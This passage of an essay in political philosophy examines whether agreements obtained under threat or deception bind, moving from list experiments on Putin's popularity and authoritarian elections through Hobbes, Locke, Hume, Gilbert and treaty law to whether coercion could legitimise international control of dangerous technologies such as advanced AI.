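People who are waiting for others also have a reason to hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which he defines as publicly expressing a preference that differs from the one you would express without social pressure (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) used the idea to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. People who dislike a government hide it while the opposition looks weak, and their silence makes the opposition look weaker. A minor event that makes the opposition seem slightly larger can then lead many of them to oppose the government openly at the same time.

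Granovetter's second crowd shows how this can happen. An observer would see one person rioting and assume the other ninety-nine were content. If one of the two people with a threshold of 2 becomes a little less afraid and his threshold falls to 1, all hundred will riot, even though the government has lost almost no private support.

This theory is easy to misuse. Anyone can claim after a revolution that the discontent was there all along, and an exile can claim before one that a popular dictator's supporters are all pretending. Testing such claims requires a way to measure opinions that people may be hiding.

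### Is Putin's popularity real?

A list experiment is designed to let people answer without revealing their view of any one person. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. People in the first group see three politicians' names and say how many they support, but not which ones. People in the second group do the same with Vladimir Putin's name added to the list. The difference between the two groups' average counts is an estimate of the proportion who support Putin.

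*Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) reports several of these experiments from Russia in early 2015. In one of them, the group without Putin on its list supported 1.11 politicians on average and the group with him supported 1.92, which implies that 81 percent supported him. When interviewers asked directly, 86 percent said they did. The gap was too small to distinguish from chance, and most of his support seemed sincere.

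The same researchers later got very different results. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2020 and 2021, the lists put Putin's support 9 to 23 points below the direct answers. In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 84 percent said directly that they supported him, but the comparable list gave 63 percent. That gap could mean that about a fifth of Russians were lying.

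However, they also tested figures whom Russians had little reason to fear discussing. In March 2021, 56 percent said directly that they supported Fidel Castro, the late Cuban leader, while the list estimate was 34 percent. For Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union until 1982, the figures were 61 and 39 percent. Respondents seem to undercount when a list is longer, whoever is on it, and this makes a politician with sincere support look like one people are afraid to oppose. The opposition leader Alexei Navalny was in prison at the time, and admitting support for him was plausibly risky. His list estimates were close to the direct ones despite this apparent undercounting, so he may have been more popular than people admitted.

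Frye and colleagues think it more likely than not that Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested, though they cannot rule out some concealment. That seems the better reading, because in June 2022 the gap was 21 points for Putin and 14 for Castro, and the 7-point difference is probably within the margin of error. The same caution would apply to a list experiment on Bukele. Even a perfect one would show only whether people were lying to pollsters, not what they would think of their president if they had a free press.

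### Whether elections make people more obedient

Rulers also hold votes to influence people who never doubted who would win. *Elections, legitimacy, and compliance in authoritarian regimes* (Williamson, 2021) used surveys from eight Arab countries to test whether this works. People who thought elections were freer and fairer were more likely to accept the regime's right to govern and less likely to protest, even if they disapproved of its performance. These people may differ from others in many ways, but an experiment in Egypt and Morocco was consistent with the surveys. Changing people's beliefs about the quality of elections affected how legitimate they considered the regime and their stated willingness to protest.

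The effect may be limited to people who are already sympathetic. FREE Policy Briefs' *Do Election Results Shape Legitimacy Perceptions in Autocracy?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,603 Russian voters judged a government formed after an imaginary election. Compared with people given no turnout information, those told that turnout was 38 percent trusted the government about 0.8 points less on a ten-point scale, and those told that it was 66 percent trusted it about 0.7 points more. The turnout figures affected only supporters of the ruling party, and they had no effect on people who believed that officials often miscounted votes.

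Adding that the leading party had won 72 percent made no clear difference. Respondents remembered its previous share as about 65 percent on average, so 72 may not have impressed them. The stronger effect of turnout is a problem for a ruler's opponents, because voting against him also raises turnout. *Voting in Authoritarian Elections* calls a version of this problem the "democrat's dilemma", in which taking part may strengthen the regime but staying home gives up a chance to register dissent or even win.

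A ruler who uses a big election win to impress supporters has the most to lose if those supporters learn that it is false. In survey experiments in Russia, Reuter and Szakonyi (2021) found that learning about fraud by ruling-party candidates reduced support most among the regime's strong backers, who were also more likely to have thought the elections honest. Arbuzova (2025), in *Fraud and Legitimacy*, finds that places with larger protests against a pension reform in 2018 had a greater increase in signs of fraud at the next parliamentary election. This would fit a government trying to repair its image where protest had damaged it most. To separate the effect of protest from other local differences, she used the ages of the population, since the reform delayed pensions more for some age groups than for others. Her result depends on the assumption that a district's age mix does not otherwise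 affect how easily officials can cheat there.

All this is better evidence about perceived legitimacy than about obedience. Williamson's experiment measured what people said about protesting, not whether they later protested. The Russian experiment asked about willingness to obey the imaginary government's laws, but FREE Policy Briefs reports effects only on trust. Neither experiment tested soldiers, judges or officials, whose cooperation a new ruler needs most. The best evidence about these groups is still historical. German judges, for example, went on applying Hitler's laws.

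### The cases compared

In most of the successful cases, the ruler used more than one method and had already weakened the people who could refuse. The table puts persuasion and manipulation in one column because they often occurred together. "Reversibility" covers the lawful ways to undo the agreement and how it actually ended.

| Case | Threat | Inducement | Persuasion or manipulation | Order of steps | Refusals | Reversibility |
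|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, 27 BC | Unspoken, after civil war and proscriptions | Money, land, cheap grain | Staged resignation, in Dio's account | Victory, then offer to resign | None recorded | Augustus ruled until he died |
| Denmark, 1660–61 | Closed gates, troops in the city | Hope of new privileges | Vague promise of a "form of government" | Hereditary crown, then absolute power | Nobles, for five days; few in 1661 | Lasted until 1848 |
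| France, 1800 | Open registers after a coup | None clear | Invented turnout | Coup, constitution in force, then vote | 1,562 officially; many abstained | Ended by military defeat |
| France, 1851 | Arrests and martial law | None clear | Real popularity, fear of disorder | Coup, then vote | About 640,000 | Ended by military defeat |
| Chile, 1980 | State of emergency | None clear | One-sided campaign | Coup, then vote seven years later | Up to a third, officially | Voters rejected Pinochet in 1988 |
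| Germany, 1933 | Arrests, armed men in the building | Promised return of freedoms already owed | False assurances about a letter | Decree and arrests, then vote | 94 deputies | Ended by military defeat |
| France, 1940 | Hints of army action, Germans nearby | Little documented | Pétain's prestige, Laval's assurances | Armistice, then vote | 80 members | Declared void in 1944 |
| France, 1958 | Planned landing near Paris | None clear | Case for avoiding civil war | Revolt, Assembly vote, then referendum | 224 deputies | Voters could still remove de Gaulle |
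| El Salvador, 2020–25 | Soldiers in the Assembly, without success; later, fear of criticising | Alleged deals with gangs | Visible fall in crime | Election, new judges, then no term limits | 3 deputies in 2025 | Election in 2027, on unequal terms |
| Pakistan, 2024–25 | Alleged abductions | Concessions to JUI-F, alleged bribes | Case for court reform | Courts first, then the army chief's powers | 16 legislators in 2024; 4 in the Assembly in 2025 | Two thirds of parliament |
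| Baruch Plan, 1946 | None for refusing to join | Eventual American disarmament | Case for inspection | Control first, disarmament last | Soviet Union | Never took effect |
| Russell's proposal, 1945–48 | War | None clear | Case for world government | Ultimatum, then signature | Never put to the Soviets | Never took effect |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 and 1995 | Pressure on some states | Aid, peaceful technology | Shared interest in fewer bombs | Bombs, then treaty, then permanence | India, Israel and Pakistan | Three months' notice |
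| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | Blacklisting or compulsion | Defence contracts | Case for military control | Contract, then new terms | Anthropic | Courts divided |
| White House accord, 2026 | None publicly known | Good relations with government | Shared safety concerns | Voluntary promises, perhaps laws later | None of the six companies | Voluntary |

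## Whether an agreement made under threat binds

All nine members of the invented parliament voted for a bill they all opposed. Suppose one of them later disobeys the ruler and says the ruler forced the vote. The model accounts for his vote but doesn't determine whether he now has to obey. Lawyers call his excuse duress. An agreement made under a wrongful threat can be void, meaning it never had any effect, or voidable, meaning it stands until the victim cancels it. Philosophers have disagreed since the seventeenth century about whether duress can undo the agreements on which governments rest.

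### Hobbes's case for keeping a forced promise

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, two years after the beheading of Charles I. The new English republic had been making men promise loyalty to it, and many royalists wondered whether they could make such a promise and would then have to keep it. Hobbes's argument that forced promises bind is spread over three chapters and has four steps.

1. Fear does not remove the will. In chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, a man who throws his goods into the sea to save the ship does so "very willingly", because he could have refused.
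2. Someone who willingly gives up a right in return for a benefit has made a covenant, or binding promise. Hobbes, in *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, which is chapter 14, gives the example of a captive who promises his enemy a ransom. The captive gets his life and the enemy gets the money.
3. People may promise out of fear anything they could lawfully have done without promising it, and once they have lawfully promised it they may not break their word.
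4. Every government rests on fear. Chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternall and Despoticall*, compares people who choose a ruler because they fear one another with people who submit to a conqueror because they fear him. If fear made promises void, nobody under either kind of government would have to obey.

Hobbes concluded that a promise to obey a conqueror is binding, and that it gives the conqueror the same rights as a ruler the people chose. By the same reasoning, he held that a weak prince who accepts a bad peace has to keep it unless a new cause for fear arises, and that even a man who promises money to a thief has to pay until the civil law releases him.

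Hobbes thought a captive is obliged to obey his conqueror only once he has promised to and the conqueror has trusted him with his bodily liberty. In his view, victory alone gives no right to rule, so a captive still in chains owes his captor nothing and may justly kill him to escape. On this account, a conqueror has a moral reason to want a promise, besides the practical reasons that led Augustus and others to seek one.

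Hobbes also set limits on promises. He argued that nobody can give up the right to resist being killed, wounded or imprisoned, and that subjects owe obedience only as long as the ruler can protect them. He also held that a promise is void if the law forbids what it promises, because the person who made it had no right to give that away.

The last of these limits matters for parliaments. A defeated prince and his conqueror have no law above them, but the French deputies of 1940 had a constitution. De Gaulle's lawyer Cassin argued that this constitution did not let them hand over the power to revise it. Hobbes's argument therefore helps a foreign conqueror more than a usurper who needs a parliament to exceed its powers, although a usurper who becomes sovereign then decides what the law allows.

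### Locke's robber and Rousseau's brigand

The first step of Hobbes's argument, that acting from fear of violence does not make an act involuntary, seems right. Aquinas held the same view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The second step is much easier to attack, because it assumes that the victor gives the captive something. In Hobbes's state of nature everyone has a right to everything, even to another person's body, so nobody is entitled to be spared and mercy is a real benefit. But if the captive was already entitled to his life, the victor gives him nothing in return for his agreement.

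John Locke thought people do have such rights before any government exists. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), a robber breaks into a house and, with a dagger at the owner's throat, makes him seal deeds conveying his estate. Locke argued that the robber gets no title to the estate, and that an unjust conqueror likewise gets no title to a country. He added that the conqueror's larger following only makes the offence worse.

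Locke then considered the reply that the conquered people submitted by their own consent. He pointed out that anyone who says this admits the conqueror needs their consent, and then asked whether a promise extorted by force counts as consent. He held that such promises "bind not at all". A man who takes a horse by force must return it at once, and a man who extorts a promise must likewise release the person who made it. If he doesn't, the victim may release himself. Locke argued that the duty to keep promises comes from the law of nature, and that extorting a promise breaks that law and so cannot create a duty under it.

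Locke grants even a conqueror with a just cause less power than Hobbes would. According to Locke, the conqueror has absolute power over the lives of those who fought unjustly against him, but none over their children or over people who stayed out of the war, and he can take property only to repair the damage done. He cannot found a lasting government on these powers.

Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), rejected the first step as well. He wrote that yielding to force "is an act of necessity, not of will", or at most of prudence. If a brigand stops a traveller, the traveller has to hand over his purse, but he has no duty to do so if he can hide it. Calling the brigand's power a right adds nothing, because the supposed right would end as soon as he lost his pistol.

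Hobbes could have accepted most of this, since he based the conqueror's right on the promise, not the force. Rousseau has a better argument against the exchange itself. Soldiers may kill enemies who are bearing arms, but once those enemies surrender, nobody has a right to kill them. The victor therefore has nothing to offer them in exchange, and the promise he extracts only continues the war in another form.

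Rousseau also objected to the content of such agreements. He held that an agreement giving one side absolute authority and requiring unlimited obedience from the other is void even if people make it willingly, and that parents cannot sign away their children's freedom. The Danish Royal Law would fail this test even if everyone who signed in 1661 had wanted to.

The fourth step of Hobbes's argument is also weaker than it looks, because Locke does not need to claim that fear alone voids a promise. If a terrified captain in a storm accepts a passing boat's offer to rescue his crew for a fair price, he ought to pay. He would owe nothing if the boat's owner had made a hole in his ship. People who set up a government because they fear one another are like the captain who accepts a fair rescue, provided that the new ruler did not cause the danger. Locke can therefore hold that promises to conquerors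 are void without voiding every promise a frightened person makes.

Hobbes has a practical point about ransoms, because if captives' promises bound nobody, captors would have less reason to let them live, and an invader might prefer destroying a country to making peace with it. But promises made at gunpoint were never very dependable. The philosopher Eric Chwang discusses a "mail-in mugger", who in effect makes his victim promise to send the money later. He argues that this is much less reliable than forcing the victim to hand it over or getting the promise without a threat, though it may still be worth trying if the mugger has little to lose. Most of the rulers in the earlier cases had less need to rely on the signers' word, because they wanted the signatures mainly for their effect on other people.

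### Few governments began with free consent

Hobbes's best reply to Locke is that hardly any state in history has had consent that wasn't extorted. If extorted consent doesn't count, then hardly anyone has ever owed obedience, which seems absurd.

David Hume wrote in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that almost every government on record was founded by usurpation or conquest. Even the English revolution of 1688, which Locke's admirers revered, changed only who was king, and a majority of about seven hundred men made that decision for nearly ten million people. In democratic Athens, counting women, slaves and foreigners, fewer than a tenth of the people who had to obey the laws had voted on them. Hume also noticed that people who all want a usurper gone may still obey him because none of them knows what the others intend. Economists later worked out this problem in detail.

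Some defenders of consent argued that people agree to a government by continuing to live under it. Hume said this was like claiming that a man consents to a ship captain's authority by staying aboard, "though he was carried on board while asleep" and would drown if he left. He added that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day cannot choose to emigrate either. Hume also imagined a usurper whose troops keep perfect order for ten or twelve years. The people never rebel, yet they hate him and cheer when their old king returns, so their obedience cannot have been consent.

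Hume rejected forced consent as firmly as Locke did, but he concluded that people ought to obey governments because society could not survive without them, not because they had consented. They ought to keep promises for much the same reason, so basing obedience on a promise explains nothing further. He thought consent was the best foundation a government could have but very rare, and that authority usually rested on long possession instead. One of his examples was Augustus, whose subjects were grateful for an authority he had established by violence.

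This is a plausible account of why people should pay taxes to a government with an ugly history, but it makes the signature irrelevant. If Danes had a duty to obey their king in 1700, on Hume's account that duty came from Denmark's need for a government and would have been just as strong if nobody had signed anything in 1661. The argument also supports obedience better than it supports permanent power. Hume distrusted violent innovation, but a need for some government is no reason to keep an absolute one when people can replace it peacefully, as the Danes did in 1849.

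Locke's defenders can also accept the historical claim that few governments began with free consent. If so, perhaps few had a full right to rule at first. This conclusion is uncomfortable, but Locke allowed later generations to supply the missing consent.

### Gilbert on coerced agreements

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, argues that coerced agreements are real agreements and create obligations, though of a limited kind. The writers discussed above instead treat an agreement as either binding or not.

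Gilbert first answers two arguments that a coerced agreement is impossible. According to one, every genuine agreement creates a moral obligation, and a coerced agreement is not genuine because it creates none. Gilbert replies that people normally know when they have made an agreement. In her example, Mike proposes to walk the dog if Jane will feed it, and Jane says that's fine. They have an agreement because each has openly expressed willingness. If agreements were by definition free of coercion, people would sometimes have to settle a delicate moral question, such as whether they had faced a threat or merely strong pressure, before they could know whether they had agreed to anything. The small states at San Francisco in 1945 knew they had signed the UN Charter, although people can still argue about whether the great powers coerced them.

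The other argument is that agreements must be voluntary and coerced acts are not. Gilbert imagines a trickster who covers up a contract to buy a house, so that Betty signs it thinking she is giving him her autograph. She never decides to buy the house. But she does decide to buy it if a gunman makes her sign, because the alternative is worse. Only the trickster's contract lacks the kind of decision that an agreement requires. Gilbert quotes the British judge Lord Scarman, who described duress as "the victim's intentional submission" when there is no other practical choice. Modern English law therefore accepts the first step of Hobbes's argument and still lets the victim get out of the contract.

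On Gilbert's account, an agreement is a joint decision. A person who decides alone to go for a walk can change her mind whenever she likes, but one party to a joint decision cannot cancel it without the other. Each party therefore has a reason to do what they agreed that is not, as Gilbert puts it in later work, a "creature of my own will". A coerced party has an obligation in this sense. Gilbert claims only that he has some reason to keep the agreement unless the other party releases him, and it does not follow that he should keep it.

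A reason of this kind is of little use to a ruler. A deputy who gave in to a threat and promised to support a dictator would have some reason to keep his word, but much stronger reasons not to help imprison people. The obligation also binds only those who made the agreement. According to a review of her later book, *A Theory of Political Obligation*, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Gilbert holds that political societies exist through a joint commitment among their members. That might explain why citizens owe one another some loyalty to common institutions, but an oath from a few hundred frightened notables would not by itself create such a commitment among millions of others.

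A ruler who is owed obedience under a promise may still lack the moral right to rule. If Locke was right that an extorter must immediately release his victim, a ruler who insists on a forced promise commits a new wrong each day, even if Gilbert is right that the obligation exists until he releases the victim. Both accounts are compatible with the view that the ruler ought to give this release, though they differ about whether the victim needs it.

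### When fear is only one of the reasons

People rarely sign an agreement for only one reason. The Centre Party's deputies in 1933 were responding to Hitler's promises and their chairman's plea for unity, as well as to the armed men in the building.

Courts have dealt with such mixtures in private contracts. In *Barton v Armstrong*, an Australian appeal that the Privy Council in London decided in 1973, a company chairman had threatened to have the managing director murdered unless the director bought him out. The managing director also thought the deal made commercial sense. A majority of the judges held that the agreement did not bind him if the threats were even one of his reasons for signing, and that the chairman had to prove they had not contributed to his decision.

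That rule would help the Centre's deputies, but it needs some adjustment for a parliament. If threatening a single member made a law void, anyone who disliked a law could threaten a member and then reveal the threat. For a vote, it makes more sense to ask whether threats might have changed the result, and to put the burden of proof on whoever made them. The amendment of 2024 passed Pakistan's Senate with one vote more than it needed, so under this test, proof that officials had threatened two senators would be enough to put the amendment in doubt. In 1933 the government would have had to show that it could have won without the arrests and the paramilitaries.

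### Deception and manipulation

A person with a dagger at his throat knows that something is wrong, but someone who has been fooled may find out years later or never, so he cannot protest at the time or refuse to carry out the agreement.

Betty's trickster deceived her about what she was signing. Political deception is usually less complete. The Danish estates knew in October 1660 that they were swearing to a hereditary king, but not that his advisers would use the oath as evidence of absolute power. If Brüning's account is right, the Centre's deputies knew exactly what the Enabling Act contained but wrongly expected a letter to restrain it. Such people have made an agreement in Gilbert's sense, but they agreed because of a falsehood told by the person who gained from it, so he cannot fairly hold them to it.

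Deception also requires a different remedy from threats. Once deceived people learn the truth, they can decide properly for the first time, provided they are free to refuse. People under threat can understand everything and still be in danger. The period for objecting should therefore start when deceived people discover the facts, or when the danger ends for people who were threatened.

Manipulation without any false statement is harder to undo because there is no lie to expose. A ruler may flood the news with true stories about crime, or keep other views off the air. People may then defend the resulting opinion as their own and repeat it in a secret ballot. Asking them again proves little while the ruler still controls what they hear. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a test for beliefs that power may have produced, but any such test needs information from sources the ruler does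 not control.

### Hácha in Berlin

Emil Hácha, a 66-year-old judge, became president of Czechoslovakia in November 1938, after Germany had taken the country's border regions. On 14 March 1939 Slovakia declared independence under German pressure, and Hácha took the train to Berlin to see Hitler.

Hitler received Hácha after one in the morning and told him that the German army would invade in a few hours. Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha collapsed, and Hitler's doctor revived him with an injection. According to the French ambassador's second-hand account, German ministers followed Hácha and his foreign minister around the table, pushing pens at them. Hácha telephoned Prague to say that the army should not resist, and at about four he signed a document stating that he confidently placed the fate of the Czech people in Hitler's hands. German troops had crossed part of the border the evening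 before.

Hitler would have taken the country anyway, so the signature mostly saved him a fight and let him say that the Czech president, Hácha, had asked for the invasion. Britain, France and the United States protested. The Soviet government added that Hácha had no authority from his people to sign.

Even Hobbes supports Hitler's case less than one might expect. In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes argues that a defeated monarch who submits to the victor also transfers his subjects' obedience, but a captive monarch does not, and his people should keep obeying the officials he appointed before his capture. Hácha had come by train and was not formally under arrest, so his case falls somewhere between the two. But his powers as president were limited, and on Hobbes's own terms a promise to give away what the law did not let him give is void.

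### The rules for treaties

Until the twentieth century, international lawyers mostly agreed with Hobbes about the weak prince. They held that threatening a negotiator personally could invalidate a treaty but threatening his country could not, because otherwise hardly any peace treaty would have been valid. This changed as states gave up the right to make war, first in a 1928 pact that Germany and Czechoslovakia both joined, and then in the 1945 UN Charter, which forbids the threat or use of force against other states.

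The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers both kinds of threat. Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if it was obtained by coercing the state's representative through acts or threats directed against him. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if it was obtained by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. The Convention does not apply to earlier treaties, but if it did, the hounding of Hácha would fall under the first rule and the threat to Prague under the second. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the articles, used his case to show that the two kinds of coercion can be hard to separate.

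A treaty that the Soviet Union signed under Russell's proposed ultimatum might also have been void under Article 52. The Charter already forbade such threats when Russell made his proposal, and the Commission thought Article 52 applied to treaties made since the Charter came into force.

Article 75 makes an exception for aggressors by leaving unaffected any treaty obligations they may incur as a result of lawful measures against their aggression. Locke gave a just conqueror a similar privilege, and Kant, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, allowed coercion against someone who is hindering another person's freedom. The exception is sensible, because otherwise a country that started a war and lost could reject any terms that stopped it from starting another. But somebody has to decide who the aggressor was. The Security Council can do so, but each of its five permanent members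 can veto a finding against itself.

Article 52 also leaves out economic pressure. At the Vienna conference, nineteen states, mostly in Africa and Asia, proposed that "force" should include economic and political pressure. Many were poor and recently independent, and were more likely to face threats to their trade and aid than an invasion. Western governments objected that the word "pressure" was so vague that a state could use it to escape almost any treaty it regretted. The nineteen did not press their proposal to a vote. The conference instead adopted a separate declaration condemning military, political and economic coercion in the making of treaties, but a breach of the declaration does not make a treaty void.

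The Western objection has some force, since all bargaining involves wanting something that the other side can withhold. On the moral baseline, a government that threatens to stop giving voluntary aid is not coercing anyone. But a government that threatens to seize another's bank deposits or break an existing trade agreement is coercing it, and Article 52 does not cover those threats either. South Korea ratified the treaty after the United States put its loans in doubt in the 1970s. The treaty was legally sound, but that shows little about how willingly South Korea agreed.

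In 1972, Iceland suggested that it had signed its 1961 fishing agreement with Britain under pressure from the Royal Navy. The International Court of Justice accepted in 1973 that a treaty concluded under the threat or use of force is void, but it would not act on a vague charge without evidence.

### Why staying quiet does not cure a forced treaty

Under Article 45, a state that discovers an error or fraud in a treaty loses the right to challenge the treaty on that ground if it then expressly agrees that the treaty is valid or behaves as though it accepts it. The rule also covers other defects, such as the bribery of a negotiator, but not coercion under Articles 51 and 52.

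Hácha's later career shows why cooperation under occupation should not make a forced treaty valid. He stayed in Prague as the nominal head of the German protectorate until 1945, appointed governments and issued appeals for calm. If such conduct could validate the treaty, every day he remained in office would have strengthened Germany's legal claim, and the occupiers would have had a reason to keep him there. Hume's usurper could have made the same argument after ten quiet years. Silence is evidence of acceptance only if people who objected would probably have spoken up, and under occupation most of them would not.

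The Commission also considered what should happen if a state escaped the threat and wanted to keep the treaty. It insisted that the treaty should still be void from the beginning, so that the state could decide as the legal equal of the one that had threatened it. If the two states then continued on the old terms, they would in effect be making a new treaty.

Whether a forced agreement is void from the start or stands until its victims overturn it affects who has to persuade whom. A divided or tired country will probably leave a standing agreement in place. If the agreement is void, the ruler has to win the people's consent, and they can ask for better terms.

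### Agreeing again after the threat has ended

Confirming an agreement later, or ratifying it, can count as fresh consent, but only under fairly demanding conditions. Locke held that people whose ancestors had submitted to force could throw off the government until they were in "a full state of liberty" to choose it, or at least had property rights and lived under standing laws that they or their representatives had freely agreed to.

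Confirming an agreement made under threat can make it binding only if the threat has ended. In Denmark it had not ended by January 1661, so the signatures collected then could not validate the agreement made the previous October. The people confirming the agreement must also know what was done to get it, and they must be the people whose rights it affects or representatives whom those people freely chose. The Reichstag's renewal of the Enabling Act in 1937 did not meet this last condition, because its members had not been freely chosen.

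It is harder to ensure that people can refuse without serious harm, because a ruler may first remove their alternatives and then ask honestly for their consent. Even the French referendum of September 1958 met this condition only in part.

Fresh consent gives a ruler authority from that point on, but it does not excuse the original threat or the punishment of people who resisted it. Some acts done without fresh consent can still be valid. Under Article 69 of the Vienna Convention, a state's good-faith acts under a void treaty, done before anyone challenged it, do not become unlawful merely because the treaty was void. A state that used coercion cannot benefit from this rule. In 1944 the French government treated the ordinary rules made under Pétain similarly.

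Concentrated power is especially hard to ratify, because by definition others cannot effectively remove the person who holds it. If he would stay in office after losing a vote, his subjects are not deciding anything. He must first make it possible for a vote to remove him. When Pinochet lost the 1988 plebiscite in Chile, the other commanders refused to help him ignore the result. Even an honest vote would bind only the people who took part. Rousseau thought that an arbitrary government could become legitimate only if every generation were able to accept or reject it, and that it would then no longer be arbitrary.

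## Whether forced agreement could legitimise control of a powerful technology

Locke held that forced promises bind nobody, but he had in mind robbers and conquerors who wanted other people's property. A government might instead want to stop a new technology from killing millions of people, and see no way to do so except by forcing every other country to accept a single authority over that technology. Its motive would be much better than a robber's, and the people it threatened might be safer under the authority than without it.

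### The emergency argument

The argument for making such a threat is that some technologies become more dangerous as more people control them, and that governments will not freely agree to put such a technology under one authority until a disaster has frightened them, when it will be too late. On this view, the government that can make a credible threat should do so, because it could get the others to agree now, with much less harm than the disaster would cause. Russell reasoned roughly like this about the atomic bomb, and people who expect engineered viruses or advanced AI to be as dangerous could do the same.

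Even small risks add up when many people take them. As an invented example, suppose that each holder of a weapon has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, independently of the others. With *n* holders over *T* years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1-0.999^{nT}$$

For twenty holders over fifty years, this is about 63 percent. For one holder, it is about 5 percent.

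But the single holder might misuse its position. If it had a one percent chance per year of becoming a tyranny that nobody could remove, the chance of that within fifty years would be about 40 percent. Which risk is worse depends on how bad each outcome would be and whether people could recover from it. Nobody has good evidence for rates like these. The danger of spread also varies between technologies. Laboratories that can make a virus can often help to make a vaccine, so closing all but one would remove some of the world's protection.

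Governments also find it hard to know whether free agreement will come too late. The great powers failed to agree on atomic energy in 1946, but most countries later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty willingly, and no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A government planning a threat has a motive to decide that negotiation is hopeless. One sign of good faith is whether it has offered to accept the inspections and limits it wants to impose on others. If it has not made that offer, it cannot know that the others would have refused it.

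The threat may also do more harm than its supporters expect. It works only if other governments believe they will be safe after signing, since otherwise they may hide their work or attack while they still can. Several governments may also be able to make such threats. If five could each issue an ultimatum, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that one was necessary, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 41 percent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the "unilateralist's curse". A general rule allowing any sufficiently worried government to threaten the others could therefore be dangerous in itself.

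Even if all the factual claims are right, they do not justify every kind of threat. Someone whose neighbour keeps explosives in a shared building may force him to remove them, but may not force him to sign over his flat. Similarly, the danger from a laboratory might justify a threat to destroy it unless it stops its work, but it does not follow that the laboratory's country must accept a permanent ruler. Demands that prevent the danger will sometimes be hard to separate from demands for wider control, because a ban needs inspectors and rules. But many of the powers that a world authority might want have nothing to do with preventing the catastrophe.

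### What a useful authority may demand

Even if the threat was necessary and the new authority does prevent a catastrophe, that authority might have no right to rule the people it saved. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) distinguishes justifying an institution from establishing its legitimacy. Justifying a kind of institution means showing that it is morally acceptable and better than doing without it. An institution is legitimate only if it has a right to impose duties on particular people, to have them obey and to use force if they do not. Simmons follows Locke in holding that this right depends on the institution's actual dealings with each person.

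He compares a state with a business. A firm may be efficient, generous and useful to its customers, but that does not entitle it to bill someone who never agreed to become a customer. Similarly, doing a stranger an unsolicited favour does not give someone the right to give him orders.

On this view, the consent obtained by the threat adds very little. It cannot make the authority legitimate, because Simmons holds that consent binds only if it is free and informed. It also does little to justify the authority, which would prevent the same catastrophe without any signatures. The signatures might make the authority more effective by persuading officials to cooperate. But this effect depends on the officials believing that the authority is legitimate, and they might stop believing it if they learned how the signatures were obtained.

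Under this standard, states could still stop a refuser who could kill everybody. Simmons holds that a state may demand of unwilling people only what one person could demand of another. One person may surely stop another from releasing a deadly virus, so a group of states could enforce a ban on releasing one, and probably on building one, without anyone's consent. But they would have no right to tax the refusers, conscript them or direct the rest of their research.

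Kant's political theory gives more support to the emergency argument. In Simmons's summary, people endanger one another's rights merely by living side by side without common laws, so everyone has a duty to join a civil society. Simmons answers that someone who stays outside a secure society but openly respects its members' rights is only a minor threat to them. That is true of a hermit but not of a state with a secret weapons laboratory, so Kant's argument is stronger for dangerous technologies than for ordinary government. Even so, it does not settle who should rule because, as Simmons points out, a duty to enter some civil society is not yet a duty to obey a particular one. A country with a duty to accept international control could fulfil it by joining a body in which it had a vote.

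### When a refusal might not count

Most people accept that consent can be void, for instance when it is given under threat. Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, asks why a refusal cannot be void as well. He imagines a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash, who tells a passenger, Joe, that she needs him to do as she says. Joe would be wrong to refuse. If his refusal counted anyway, he would escape her authority only because he was despicable. Estlund concludes that the refusal is void and that Joe is under her authority as if he had agreed. He calls this "normative consent".

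Joe has a duty to follow the attendant's instructions, not just to help the injured as he thinks best. Suppose she tells him to fetch bandages, and he correctly believes that they should secure the drinking water first. Estlund argues that, unless the stakes are especially high, Joe should fetch the bandages because she is in charge.

A government that controls a dangerous technology would have a weaker claim to authority than the flight attendant. She has relevant training, did not cause the crash, and will lose her authority when the rescue ends, whereas the government may have created the danger and would gain lasting power over everyone it commanded. The importance of its task would not be enough to give it authority. Estlund notes that even if building a temple to the true god had great value, a believer could not require others to help build it.

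Estlund's theory is also too weak to support the emergency argument. A man may be wrong to refuse to lend his car to a friend who has often lent him hers, but she is still not permitted to take it. Estlund admits that he has no general test for when a wrongful refusal is void. He also says that a void refusal creates a duty to obey but does not permit anyone to do anything, including interfere with the refuser's person or property. So even if a country's refusal of international control were wrong and void, that alone would not permit another country to bomb its laboratories.

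In practice, somebody has to decide whether a refusal is wrong. Baruch could have said that the Soviets were wrong to refuse inspection, and Gromyko could have said that the Americans were wrong to refuse to disarm first. If the stronger side decided, it could declare every refusal void and would never need anyone's agreement. The refuser can't be the only judge either, since Joe would find his own refusal justified. A court that neither side controlled would be a better judge than either of them, but the emergency argument depends on there being no time to agree on one.

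*Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* discusses another of Estlund's principles that might restrain the powerful. Under this "general acceptability requirement", political power needs a justification that all qualified points of view could accept. A government could not meet the requirement just by being right about the danger. But people would disagree about which points of view were qualified, and the powerful would again have an interest in the answer.

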